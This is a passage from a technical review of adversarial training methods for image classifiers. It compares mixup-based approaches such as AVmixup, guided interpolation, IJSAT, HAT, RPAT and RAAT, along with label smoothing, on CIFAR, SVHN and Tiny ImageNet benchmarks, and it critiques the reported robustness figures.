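Every form of mixing lowered clean accuracy. The full joint method lost 3.5 points on clean images. It gained 3.9 points under PGD-20 but only 1.4 under AutoAttack, the stronger test. Mix then attack lost 4.8 points on clean images, and it gained 1.9 under PGD-20 but lost 0.2 under AutoAttack.

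Separate perturbations lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points, whether λ was fixed or learned, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about half a point. A shared perturbation makes the attack weaker because the same change to the image has to work against two different blends. Learning λ gave a better trade-off, lowering clean accuracy by 0.7 points and raising accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 0.7 points. However, this comparison may not isolate the effect of learning, because the lower limit of 0.65 on λ excludes nearly even blends, which make up about a fifth of the draws from Beta(0.5, 0.5) without a limit.

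Training with the joint attack, using fixed λ and separate perturbations, gave accuracy 2.0 points higher on clean images and 1.1 points higher under AutoAttack than mixing first and then attacking. The two attacks can reach the same inputs, so a larger search region cannot explain the difference. The cause could be the different starting points and clipping, or some other difference in the code. It could also be chance, since Bunk and colleagues report only one result per setting.

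### Attack then mix without the clean loss

Interpolated adversarial training adds a mixup loss on clean images, which Bunk and colleagues left out to compare the attacks alone. Without this loss, attacking images and then mixing them gave 0.8 points lower clean accuracy than plain adversarial training and 0.7 points lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

Lamb and colleagues found a gain of 4.0 points of clean accuracy on the same architecture, over a baseline that also trained on clean images. Bunk and colleagues' results suggest that this gain came from blending the clean images, not the attacked ones, but the two experiments also differ in their optimiser and mixing distribution. Bunk and colleagues blended more mildly, because their Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution gives one image at least 90% of the weight in about 41% of draws, against 20% for Lamb and colleagues' uniform distribution.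 Keeping both losses and applying mixup to only one of them at a time would settle which blending produced the gain.

If the inference is right, a trainer who wants clean accuracy could blend only the clean half of the batch and attack the other half as usual. Bunk and colleagues suggested combining their joint attack with a loss on clean images but did not try the combination.

### A wider network and CIFAR-100

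On a wide residual network, WRN-34, Bunk and colleagues used ten PGD steps and the standard version of AutoAttack. Clean accuracy fell from 86.20% to 85.11%, while accuracy rose from 51.99% to 52.64% under AutoAttack and by 1.8 points under PGD-10. They built this experiment on Rice and colleagues' code, and the baseline's 56.54% under PGD-10 nearly matches the best checkpoint of Rice and colleagues' wide network. The figures therefore probably come from best checkpoints, in which case the small gain is not just an effect of robust overfitting in the baseline.

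The same experiment tested a correction to the labels. A perturbation can push x_i towards or away from x_j, so a label based on λ may not match the blend's true position between the two images. Bunk and colleagues proposed computing the label's weight by projecting the blend onto the line between the two perturbed images. With this correction, clean accuracy was 85.04% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.69%, both within 0.1 points of the results without it. They concluded that a perturbation rarely lines up with the direction from one image to the other.

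A simpler explanation is that the published formula always returns λ itself. The blend is λ times one perturbed image plus 1 − λ times the other, so it already lies on the line between them, at the position λ specifies. A real correction would project the blend onto the line between the original images. If the code follows the formula, the two results are repeat runs of one method, and the tiny difference between them gives a rough estimate of the random variation on this network.

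On CIFAR-100, Bunk and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with PGD but not with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only, no mixing | 56.7% | 24.9% |
| Mix then attack | 50.3% | 28.5% |
| Attack then mix | 55.7% | 27.2% |
| Joint, fixed λ, shared perturbations | 55.1% | 27.9% |
| Joint, fixed λ, separate perturbations | 53.8% | 29.2% |
| Joint, learned λ, shared perturbations | 53.7% | 28.6% |
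| Joint, learned λ, separate perturbations | 52.0% | 29.1% |

On CIFAR-100, all the mixing methods look more robust than plain adversarial training, including attack then mix, which had not helped on CIFAR-10. Extra training examples may help more on CIFAR-100 because it has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. But learning λ no longer helped. With separate perturbations, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and left robustness unchanged. The robustness gains from mixing may be overestimated, since the CIFAR-10 gains shrank considerably under AutoAttack.

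### Guided interpolation

In guided interpolation, Chen and colleagues also blend images before attacking them, but they choose which images to blend. They call a training image attackable if PGD makes the current network misclassify it. Fewer images are attackable as training goes on. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the share of attackable images dropped sharply after they cut the learning rate at epoch 30, just when robust test accuracy began to fall. To counter this, they make new attackable examples from the ones that remain.

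During each epoch, the trainer records which original images the network misclassifies under attack. For the next epoch, it pairs these images at random and averages the images and labels in each pair. Every batch contains 64 original images and 64 blends, and the network trains only on the PGD-attacked versions. The baselines use 128 attacked originals per batch, so the amount of data is the same. In the main experiments, blending begins only after epoch 30 of 60, because attackable images are plentiful before then.

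A blend counts as attackable if the attack makes the network assign it to a class that neither source image belongs to. For example, an even blend of a cat and a dog is attackable if the attack makes the network classify it as a frog, but not if the network classifies it as a dog. About 90% of the guided blends were attackable throughout training, far more than with ordinary mixup.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The numbers in brackets are the change from the same method without guided interpolation. GAIRAT is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, and FastAT uses a single attack step.

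| Network and base method | Checkpoint | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | Best | 81.59% (−0.13) | 53.57% (+2.52) | 47.91% (+0.66) |
| ResNet-18, PGD training | Last | 83.15% (−1.62) | 52.06% (+6.59) | 45.59% (+2.31) |
| WRN-32-10, PGD training | Best | 86.49% (−0.24) | 55.92% (+2.26) | 51.92% (+0.96) |
| WRN-32-10, PGD training | Last | 86.14% (−0.74) | 51.42% (+3.48) | 46.70% (+0.88) |
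| WRN-34-10, TRADES | Best | 83.64% (−1.28) | 57.45% (+2.12) | 53.37% (+0.83) |
| WRN-32-10, GAIRAT | Best | 84.59% (−1.72) | 64.97% (+8.28) | 44.84% (+2.58) |
| WRN-32-10, FastAT | Best | 88.83% (+0.45) | 48.42% (+2.28) | 41.91% (−1.79) |

Guided interpolation raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by between half a point and one point at the best checkpoint, and barely reduced clean accuracy. This was a better trade-off than the joint attack achieved on either network. However, the gains are small, and Chen and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs. On ResNet-18, TRADES without blending reached 48.53% under AutoAttack with 81.28% clean accuracy, so it was slightly more robust than PGD training with guided interpolation.

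The benefit of guided interpolation was again overstated when measured with PGD-20. On ResNet-18 at the best checkpoint, about three quarters of the gain disappeared under AutoAttack. With GAIRAT, guided interpolation gave the highest PGD-20 accuracy in the table, but the network's accuracy was 20 points lower under AutoAttack, below that of a network trained with plain PGD. With FastAT on the wide network, guided interpolation raised accuracy under PGD-20 but lowered it under AutoAttack. On SVHN, with a budget of 4/255, the gain was 3.5 points under PGD-20 but only 0.2 under the CW attack, and clean accuracy fell from 95.67% to 94.98%.

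The mixing weight λ controls the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Chen and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 experiment with λ fixed at values from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.1, clean accuracy was 84.42% and accuracy under the CW attack was 46.85%, compared with 81.59% and 50.07% at 0.5. Plain PGD training came close to the λ = 0.5 result on both measures, so switching from it to mixing at λ = 0.1 would gain 2.7 points of clean accuracy but lose 3.0 points under CW. Chen and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on these variants.

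### IJSAT and the latent-space attack

Lau and colleagues blend first and then attack in two ways at once. Their method, interpolated joint space adversarial training (IJSAT), uses a flow model, a generative network G that can turn a list of numbers into an image and recover the same numbers from the image. The list is called a latent vector, and small changes to it tend to alter shapes and textures instead of adding noise to individual pixels. The trainer blends two images into x_m, converts the blend to its latent vector, and trains the classifier on

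$$G\big(G^{-1}(x_m)+\zeta\big)+\delta$$

where ζ is a perturbation of the latent vector and δ an ordinary perturbation of the image. Ten attack steps adjust both to raise the loss, with a limit of 0.02 on each latent value and 8/255 on δ. Because ζ also changes colour values, the total change to the image can exceed 8/255. The classifier does not need the flow model once training is over.

Lau and colleagues added these changes one at a time to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The elastic attack played no part in training.

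| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.15% | 49.85% | 44.71% | 45.16% |
| Joint space attack, no mixing | 82.75% | 53.15% | 47.47% | 59.67% |
| Joint space attack, then mix | 83.08% | 53.12% | 47.59% | 59.65% |
| Mix, then joint space attack (IJSAT) | 83.16% | 53.68% | 47.58% | 59.74% |

Nearly all the gain in robustness came from the latent-space attack. The order of mixing and attack made a difference of 0.01 points under AutoAttack, and both orders did slightly better than no mixing, although Lau and colleagues argue that mixing after the attack harms robustness. Their mixing was very weak, so the order was unlikely to have much effect. Bunk and colleagues mixed more strongly and found a larger effect. Mixing before the attack gave 0.5 points more robustness than mixing after it, but 4.0 points less accuracy on clean images.

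A larger total perturbation does not fully explain the gain. When Lau and colleagues doubled the budget of ordinary PGD training to 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 47.32%, but clean accuracy fell to 68.91%. A more serious concern is that they do not state which checkpoint they used. In their plots, robust accuracy falls late in training without mixing but holds steady with IJSAT. The ResNet-18 that Chen and colleagues trained with plain PGD reached 47.25% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint, nearly the same as IJSAT, though its clean accuracy was lower, at 81.72%.

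In the same comparison, TRADES reached 48.87% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.3 points above IJSAT, with 82.86% clean accuracy. It did so without training a second network to generate images. On CIFAR-100, IJSAT had 55.83% clean accuracy and 23.97% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with PGD training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.9 points higher.

Lau and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 96.9% for IJSAT on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training and 95.9% for mixup. They trained this network with the latent-space perturbation alone, without δ. They give no robust accuracy for it, so the result shows only that latent perturbations can serve as ordinary data augmentation.

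### M-TLAT and targeted labels

M-TLAT, short for "mixup and targeted labeling adversarial training", aims at a broader kind of robustness that includes noise, blur and rotation. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, blend two images and then take a single FGSM step that pushes the blend towards a chosen target class. They also mix that class into the label:

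$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=x_m-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_m,t)\big),\qquad y_{\mathrm{adv}}=(1-a)\,y_m+a\,t$$

Here t is the label of the target class and a is its weight. The minus sign makes the step lower the loss for the target instead of raising the loss for the correct answer. If the blend is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, the target is "ship" and a = 0.1, the new label is 0.63 cat, 0.27 dog and 0.1 ship. The weight on "ship" reflects the evidence for that class that the perturbation has added. Each batch also contains unattacked mixup images, which should help clean accuracy.

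M-TLAT trains with a single attack step, which is a reason to doubt that it resists stronger attacks. Single-step training did not protect Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network against multi-step attacks. Chen and colleagues also object that M-TLAT uses ordinary mixup, whose linear behaviour they expect to harm robustness.

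## Adversarial vertex mixup and labels that soften along the perturbation

*Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020) introduced AVmixup, which trains a network on points between a clean image and an exaggerated adversarial version of it, with labels that get softer as the points get further from the clean image. Ordinary mixup blends one image with another, which moves it in a direction that an attacker would be unlikely to choose. On CIFAR-10, AVmixup gave 93.24% clean accuracy, 6.4 points more than PGD training, and raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 11.9 points. However, a limited literature search found no test of AVmixup with AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. Related methods that have AutoAttack results show much smaller gains.

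### Adversarial feature overfitting

Lee and colleagues wanted to explain why adversarially trained networks resist attacks much better on training images than on test images. They studied a model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and d + 1 features in place of pixels:

$$x_1\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_A^2),\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\sigma_B^2)$$

The first number in each bracket is the feature's mean and the second is its variance. σ_A is much smaller than σ_B, and η is a small positive number. The feature x₁ is robust because it almost always has the same sign as the label, and a small attack cannot change that. The other d features are weak because each is only weakly correlated with the label, and a small attack can reverse that correlation.

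Lee and colleagues then assume that the training set is too small to represent every weak feature correctly. In the sample, c of the weak features happen to look exactly like x₁, with mean y and variance σ_A². These features are misleading because they are weak on new data. The other d − c weak features keep their true distribution.

The classifier adds up the features, using non-negative weights that sum to 1, and predicts the sign of the result. Theorems 2 and 3 give the weight w_B on each correctly represented weak feature that minimises the variance of this sum. On the training sample (Theorem 2), the best w_B is approximately zero. On the true distribution (Theorem 3), it is

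$$w_B=\frac{c}{cd+2c+1}$$

Both results assume that σ_A is negligible next to σ_B. Theorem 3 also assumes that x₁ and the misleading features have the same weight, because the classifier cannot tell them apart in the sample. With d = 10 and c = 4, w_B is 4/49, or about 0.08. If σ_B = 1, these weights give the sum a variance of 0.08 on new data, half the 0.16 from setting w_B to zero.

Adversarial training pushes w_B towards zero. If the budget ε is larger than η, the attack reverses the average direction of each weak feature, so training keeps lowering that feature's weight. The misleading features keep their weight because they look strong in the sample. Lee and colleagues call this adversarial feature overfitting.

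The theorems concern variance, though, and low variance does not guarantee high robust accuracy. Another theorem in the paper links the two only when the class means stay fixed, and changing the weights also moves the means. In the example above, with η = 0.1 and ε = 0.15, the classifier with w_B = 0 is right 63% of the time on attacked data from the true distribution, while the one with Theorem 3's weights is right 56% of the time. More generally, if ε exceeds η and robust accuracy above 50% is possible, w_B = 0 gives the highest robust accuracy, because the attack reverses the weak features, which then only add noise and shift the output toward the wrong class. A small weight on these features helps on unattacked data. The model therefore explains a loss of clean accuracy better than a loss of robustness.

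The experimental evidence for adversarial feature overfitting is also indirect. During PGD training of a wide network on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy under PGD-10 began to fall about halfway through, at the first cut in the learning rate, whereas with AVmixup it kept rising. The drop is the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described, and the accuracy curves do not show which features the network relied on. Lee and colleagues propose soft labels to keep the weights on weak features above zero, but none of their theorems covers soft labels.

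### One training step of AVmixup

For each image x with label y, the trainer does the following:

1. Run PGD to find a perturbation δ.
2. Multiply δ by a factor γ of at least 1. The point x + γδ is called the adversarial vertex.
3. Draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1 and pick the corresponding point between the clean image and the vertex.
4. Blend two smoothed labels with the same λ, one for each end of the line.
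5. Update the network on this one point and label.

If q(s) is the smoothed label with probability s on the true class, the training example is

$$\tilde x=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)(x+\gamma\delta)=x+(1-\lambda)\gamma\delta,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda\,q(s_1)+(1-\lambda)\,q(s_2)$$

For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues used γ = 2, s₁ = 1.0 and s₂ = 0.1. In the table's example, PGD raises a colour value of 100 by the full budget of 8.

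| λ | Colour value | Label, true class | Label, each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean image) | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 104 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 (ordinary adversarial example) | 108 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 112 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| 0 (adversarial vertex) | 116 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With ten classes, s₂ = 0.1 makes the label at the vertex uniform, so it carries no information about the class. At every other point on the line, the true class is still the most likely. A network that matched these labels exactly would classify the ordinary adversarial example correctly, and its logit for the true class would exceed each of the others by ln 11, or about 2.4.

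Half the sampled points lie outside the budget. About an eighth lie within 2/255 of the clean image and have labels that give the true class a probability of at least 89%. Training on these nearly clean images resembles training on a mixed batch, so it could raise clean accuracy even without the soft labels.

The method adds almost no computation to PGD training. Unlike mixup, it doesn't use a second image, and it divides the remaining probability equally among the wrong classes, so "dog" gets no more weight than "frog" even if the attack makes a cat look more like a dog.

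### Why the line extends beyond the budget

Lee and colleagues tested other settings on CIFAR-10 and measured robustness with PGD-10.

| γ | s₁ | s₂ | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 92.88% | 7.43% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 92.59% | 14.07% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 91.29% | 42.49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 90.12% | 47.36% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 92.63% | 53.19% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 91.78% | 51.43% |
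| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 92.04% | 49.33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 84.93% | 53.06% |

With γ = 1 and s₂ = 0.1, the ordinary adversarial example gets the uniform label. The network therefore learns to assign equal probability to every class on the inputs it is supposed to classify correctly, and it loses nearly all its robustness.

The labels inside the budget do not fully explain the method's robustness. With γ = 1, s₁ = 1.0 and s₂ = 0.5, the ordinary adversarial example gets 0.50 on the true class, close to the 0.55 it gets in the main setting, but accuracy under PGD-10 was 10.7 points lower. The main setting also trains on points outside the budget. Lee and colleagues explain that PGD often leaves perturbations short of the limit for many colour values, so training has to stretch them to cover the whole permitted region.

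These tests probably used a different network or training schedule from the main experiment, in which the setting with 53.19% here reached 62.67%.

### Results under PGD and CW

The main experiments used WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, WRN-16-8 on SVHN, and a pre-activation ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. The perturbation budget was 8/255 throughout.

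| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.88% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | AVmixup | 93.24% | 58.23% | 53.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 61.29% | 25.17% | 22.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | AVmixup | 74.81% | 38.49% | 23.46% |
| SVHN | PGD | 92.40% | 58.22% | not given |
| SVHN | AVmixup | 95.59% | 61.90% | not given |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD | 41.67% | 13.14% | not given |
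| Tiny ImageNet | AVmixup | 54.27% | 20.31% | not given |

AVmixup raised clean accuracy on every dataset, by up to 13.5 points. Its gain in robustness depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 11.9 points under PGD-20 but 6.3 under CW, which attacks the logit margin. On CIFAR-100, it was 13.3 points under PGD-20 but 0.5 under CW, where plain label smoothing with s = 0.8 did better than AVmixup, at 26.15%. The gains on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet are hard to interpret without CW results.

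Increasing the number of PGD attack steps from 10 to 20 also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 4.4 points for AVmixup and 1.4 points for PGD training. Lee and colleagues did not test this version of AVmixup against attacks with more steps.

The CIFAR-10 baseline was also weak. Its accuracy under PGD-10 was 47.69%, about what Rice and colleagues measured after robust overfitting, so it probably overfitted too. With early stopping, their plain PGD training reached 57.7% under PGD-20. Chen and colleagues trained a wide network with PGD, and its best checkpoint had 53.66% accuracy under CW, within 0.1 points of AVmixup. Against these baselines, AVmixup has no clear advantage in robustness, though its clean accuracy is 6 to 7 points higher.

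Lee and colleagues also compared AVmixup with TRADES, using the TRADES code. AVmixup reached 90.36% clean accuracy and 58.27% accuracy under PGD-20, while TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.92% and 56.61%. The paper gives no CW result for this version of AVmixup, and its clean accuracy was 2.9 points lower than in the main experiment.

### Lee and colleagues' explanation for the smaller gain under CW

Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker CW results to linear interpolation. In their view, a network trained on interpolated points learns the features of those points very closely and generalises poorly to others. AVmixup trains on perturbations from PGD with cross-entropy, so it may not withstand attacks that find different perturbations.

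They tested this idea with random noise in place of attacks. The networks in the table had no adversarial training.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.52% | 85.80% |
| Mixup | 95.93% | 88.97% |
| Noise | 92.77% | 92.96% |
| Noise and mixup | 92.56% | 94.85% |

The network trained with both noise and mixup was 2.3 points more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, while the gap was 0.2 points with noise alone. Mixup made the network fit its training distribution more closely, but random noise is very different from an attack that responds to the network. The experiment also could not rule out gradient masking as a cause of the high PGD accuracy.

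Transfer attacks gave mixed evidence about gradient masking. The AVmixup network kept 68.51% accuracy on adversarial examples made on the PGD-trained network, compared with 58.23% on examples made on itself. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that its gradients do not mislead attacks. But the PGD-trained network kept 72.30% accuracy on examples made on the AVmixup network and only about 65% on examples made on two networks trained with label smoothing, so the attacks transferred from AVmixup were the weakest. AVmixup's gradients may be less useful to an attacker, or its network may rely on different features from the others.

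### Combining AVmixup with feature scattering

If AVmixup fits its training perturbations too closely, more varied perturbations should help. Lee and colleagues therefore combined AVmixup with feature scattering, a one-step training attack that perturbs all the images in a batch together. They evaluated both methods at the end of training.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
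| CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering | 90.22% | 67.35% | 58.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | With AVmixup | 92.37% | 81.88% | 69.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | Feature scattering | 74.90% | 42.77% | 24.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | With AVmixup | 78.62% | 46.29% | 31.22% |
| SVHN | Feature scattering | 96.42% | 46.98% | 38.89% |
| SVHN | With AVmixup | 96.07% | 70.24% | 62.01% |

The gain now extends to the CW attack, but there is little reason to trust these figures. Feature scattering's robust accuracy later fell sharply under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the combination was also more accurate under FGSM (78.92%) than on clean images (78.62%). With γ = 2 on CIFAR-10, one setting reached 95.86% under FGSM but only 52.87% under PGD-20. If a single gradient step makes images easier to classify, the gradient at the clean image must be misleading. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the CIFAR-100 result to close fitting, since γ = 1.5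 places the average training point further from the clean image.

The best label settings Lee and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (γ = 1, s₁ = 0.5 and s₂ = 0.7) make the label firmer rather than softer as the image moves away from the clean one. Results depended strongly on these values. Lowering s₂ from 0.7 to 0.3 on CIFAR-10 cut accuracy under PGD-20 from 82.31% to 57.67%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the values need tuning for each dataset.

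### Helper-based adversarial training

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, also train on points beyond the budget, but give each point a definite class. They argue that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary unnecessarily far from the images in certain adversarial directions, which lowers clean accuracy. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled examples to pull the boundary back.

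The trainer first trains an ordinary network on clean images. The robust network then minimises a version of the TRADES loss with a third term, which Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, set out as follows:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)+h\,L\big(\theta,\;x+2\delta,\;F_{\mathrm{std}}(x+\delta)\big)$$

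Here F_std(x + δ) is the class the ordinary network predicts for the adversarial example, and h is the weight on the new term. The point x + 2δ, called the helper example, is AVmixup's adversarial vertex with γ = 2.

If the ordinary network classifies an attacked cat as a dog, the KL term trains the robust network to keep classifying x + δ as a cat, while the helper term trains it to classify x + 2δ as a dog. If both terms succeed, the decision boundary lies between x + δ and x + 2δ. If the ordinary network still classifies the attacked image as a cat, the helper term pushes the boundary further out. AVmixup would label the vertices in both cases in the same uniform way.

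On their code page, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% robust accuracy, apparently under AutoAttack, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With additional training images, a pre-activation ResNet-18 reached 89.02% and 57.67%, but those runs also use improvements from other papers, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of the helper examples.

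Yang and colleagues compared the method with PGD training and TRADES on WRN-34-10, averaging three runs.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | HAT | 86.98% | 56.81% | 54.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 62.20% | 32.27% | 28.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 62.23% | 33.45% | 29.07% |
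| CIFAR-100 | HAT | 60.42% | 33.75% | 29.42% |

On CIFAR-10, HAT had 1.1 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and 0.3 points more robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which supports Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's claim of a better trade-off. Compared with PGD training, it gained 0.7 points under AutoAttack and nothing on clean images. On CIFAR-100, it had the highest robust accuracy of the three methods but the lowest clean accuracy, even though it is meant to recover clean accuracy.

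Results on a smaller network suggest the opposite. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) list results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in *Robust Alignment*. HAT has 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.56% and 25.02% for PGD training. They took the HAT figures from earlier publications but trained the PGD network themselves, so differences in training could account for part of the gap.

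### Smooth changes in the logits

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, keep the labels as they are and constrain the logits along the perturbation. They started from the observation that, in a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, successful attacks changed the logits less on average than failed ones. In an ordinary network tested with random noise, the successful perturbations changed the logits more. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training makes a network too insensitive to perturbations of difficult images, so it doesn't use information that could help place the decision boundary.

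The observation may have a simpler explanation. An image close to the decision boundary needs only a small change in its logits to cross it, so successful attacks may involve small logit changes even if the network has not overfit those images.

Their method, robust perception adversarial training (RPAT), takes the point halfway between a clean image x and its adversarial version x + δ. It penalises any difference between the change in the logits over the first half of the path and the change over the second half:

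$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+v\cdot\mathrm{MSE}\Big(\frac{z(x+\tfrac12\delta)-z(x)}{1/2},\;\frac{z(x+\delta)-z(x+\tfrac12\delta)}{1/2}\Big)$$

Here z gives the logits, MSE is the average squared difference over the classes, and v is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 6 on the clean image and 2 on the adversarial one. A midpoint value of 4 gives no penalty. If the midpoint value is 5.5, the two rates of change are −1 and −7, and this logit contributes a squared difference of 36.

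AVmixup's labels specify how confident the network should be at each point. RPAT does not set how much the logits change, only that they change steadily. Wang and Liu intended the network to respond to the perturbation, but the penalty only discourages abrupt changes, so logits that do not change at all also satisfy it.

They added the penalty to several training methods on a ResNet-18 and averaged three runs, using the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified images. Consistency-AT encourages the model to make matching predictions on attacked versions of two random augmentations of an image, such as different crops.

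| Dataset | Base method | Clean, base | Clean, with RPAT | AutoAttack, base | AutoAttack, with RPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.92% | 83.20% | 46.74% | 48.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.67% | 80.02% | 47.62% | 47.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 77.93% | 75.44% | 46.70% | 47.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency-AT | 83.42% | 84.12% | 47.72% | 48.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 56.56% | 58.22% | 25.02% | 24.88% |
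| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 55.39% | 57.50% | 24.51% | 25.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency-AT | 58.53% | 60.33% | 25.39% | 26.31% |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD | 46.32% | 47.68% | 17.07% | 17.77% |

With PGD training on CIFAR-10, RPAT raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3. The gain under PGD-20 was 0.7 points, so the benefit did not shrink under the stronger attack as it did for guided interpolation. On CIFAR-100 the gain was mostly in clean accuracy. The clearest exception was MART on CIFAR-10, where RPAT lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3.

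Wang and Liu also added RPAT to ReBAT, a stronger method that includes weight averaging. With WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 85.25% to 86.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 54.78% to 54.97%. PGD training with weight averaging alone had a higher clean accuracy of 87.66%, but only 52.65% under AutoAttack.

### Blending two attacked versions of one image

Wang, Ye and colleagues use interpolation differently and also weaken the attack on some images. They first identified images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could get misclassified with less than a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Reducing or removing the training perturbation on these images hardly changed the robustness of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, though it did affect clean accuracy. Their method, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), therefore uses smaller perturbations for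 images near the decision boundary.

RAAT also makes two random augmentations of each image, ẋ and ẍ, and attacks both to get ẋ′ and ẍ′. It then trains the network so that

$$f(\lambda\dot x'+(1-\lambda)\ddot x')\;\approx\;\lambda f(\dot x)+(1-\lambda)f(\ddot x)$$

where f gives the network's prediction. The order is attack then mix, as in interpolated adversarial training, but both inputs come from the same photograph, and the network's own predictions serve as the soft label. Wang, Ye and colleagues want the network's internal response to change in step with the perturbation. Yet the right-hand side of their published definition uses the unattacked versions, so this term also rewards a network whose predictions ignore the attack.

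On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for PGD training. RPAT did almost as well as RAAT. On WRN-28-10, clean accuracy barely changed, from 87.49% to 87.54%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.96% to 51.76%.

Wang, Ye and colleagues also combined their method with ReBAT on a pre-activation ResNet-18. Clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.72% to 51.65%. The same comparison lists RPAT at 82.27% and 50.75%, barely above ReBAT, but Wang and Liu had reported 82.63% and 51.00% for what appears to be the same combination. Because these results differ even though the two papers share a first author, differences of a few tenths of a point between these methods are not reliable evidence that one is better.

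## Soft labels on adversarial examples

AVmixup softens the label more as an image moves further along its perturbation. Label smoothing gives all adversarial examples of a class the same soft label. In distillation, a second network supplies the label, so the softness can differ from image to image. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing adds less than one percentage point of robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, and labels from a second network add at most about two. Clean accuracy rises or falls slightly.

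Some researchers hoped that soft labels could replace adversarial examples. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 with heavy smoothing or with a penalty on large logits, and reported that the penalty gave more robustness than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. It also saved computation, because one training step with seven-step PGD takes as long as eight steps without attacks. But *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) notes that adaptive attacks and longer attacks defeat networks trained with smoothing but without adversarial examples. The methods below all keep the adversarial examples.

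### The logit gap that label smoothing rewards

The loss on a smoothed label q is lowest when the predicted probabilities p equal q. Because the network computes its probabilities from logits, the ratio p_y/p_k equals e^(z_y − z_k), where y is the true class and k any other class. Setting p equal to q gives the best gap between the two logits:

$$z_y-z_k=\ln\frac{s}{(1-s)/(K-1)}=\ln\frac{s(K-1)}{1-s}$$

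For ten classes, the gap is 4.39 at s = 0.9, 3.58 at s = 0.8 and 2.60 at s = 0.6. It shrinks to zero at s = 0.1, where the label is uniform. For the same s, the gap is larger with more classes, so s = 0.9 gives 6.79 on CIFAR-100.

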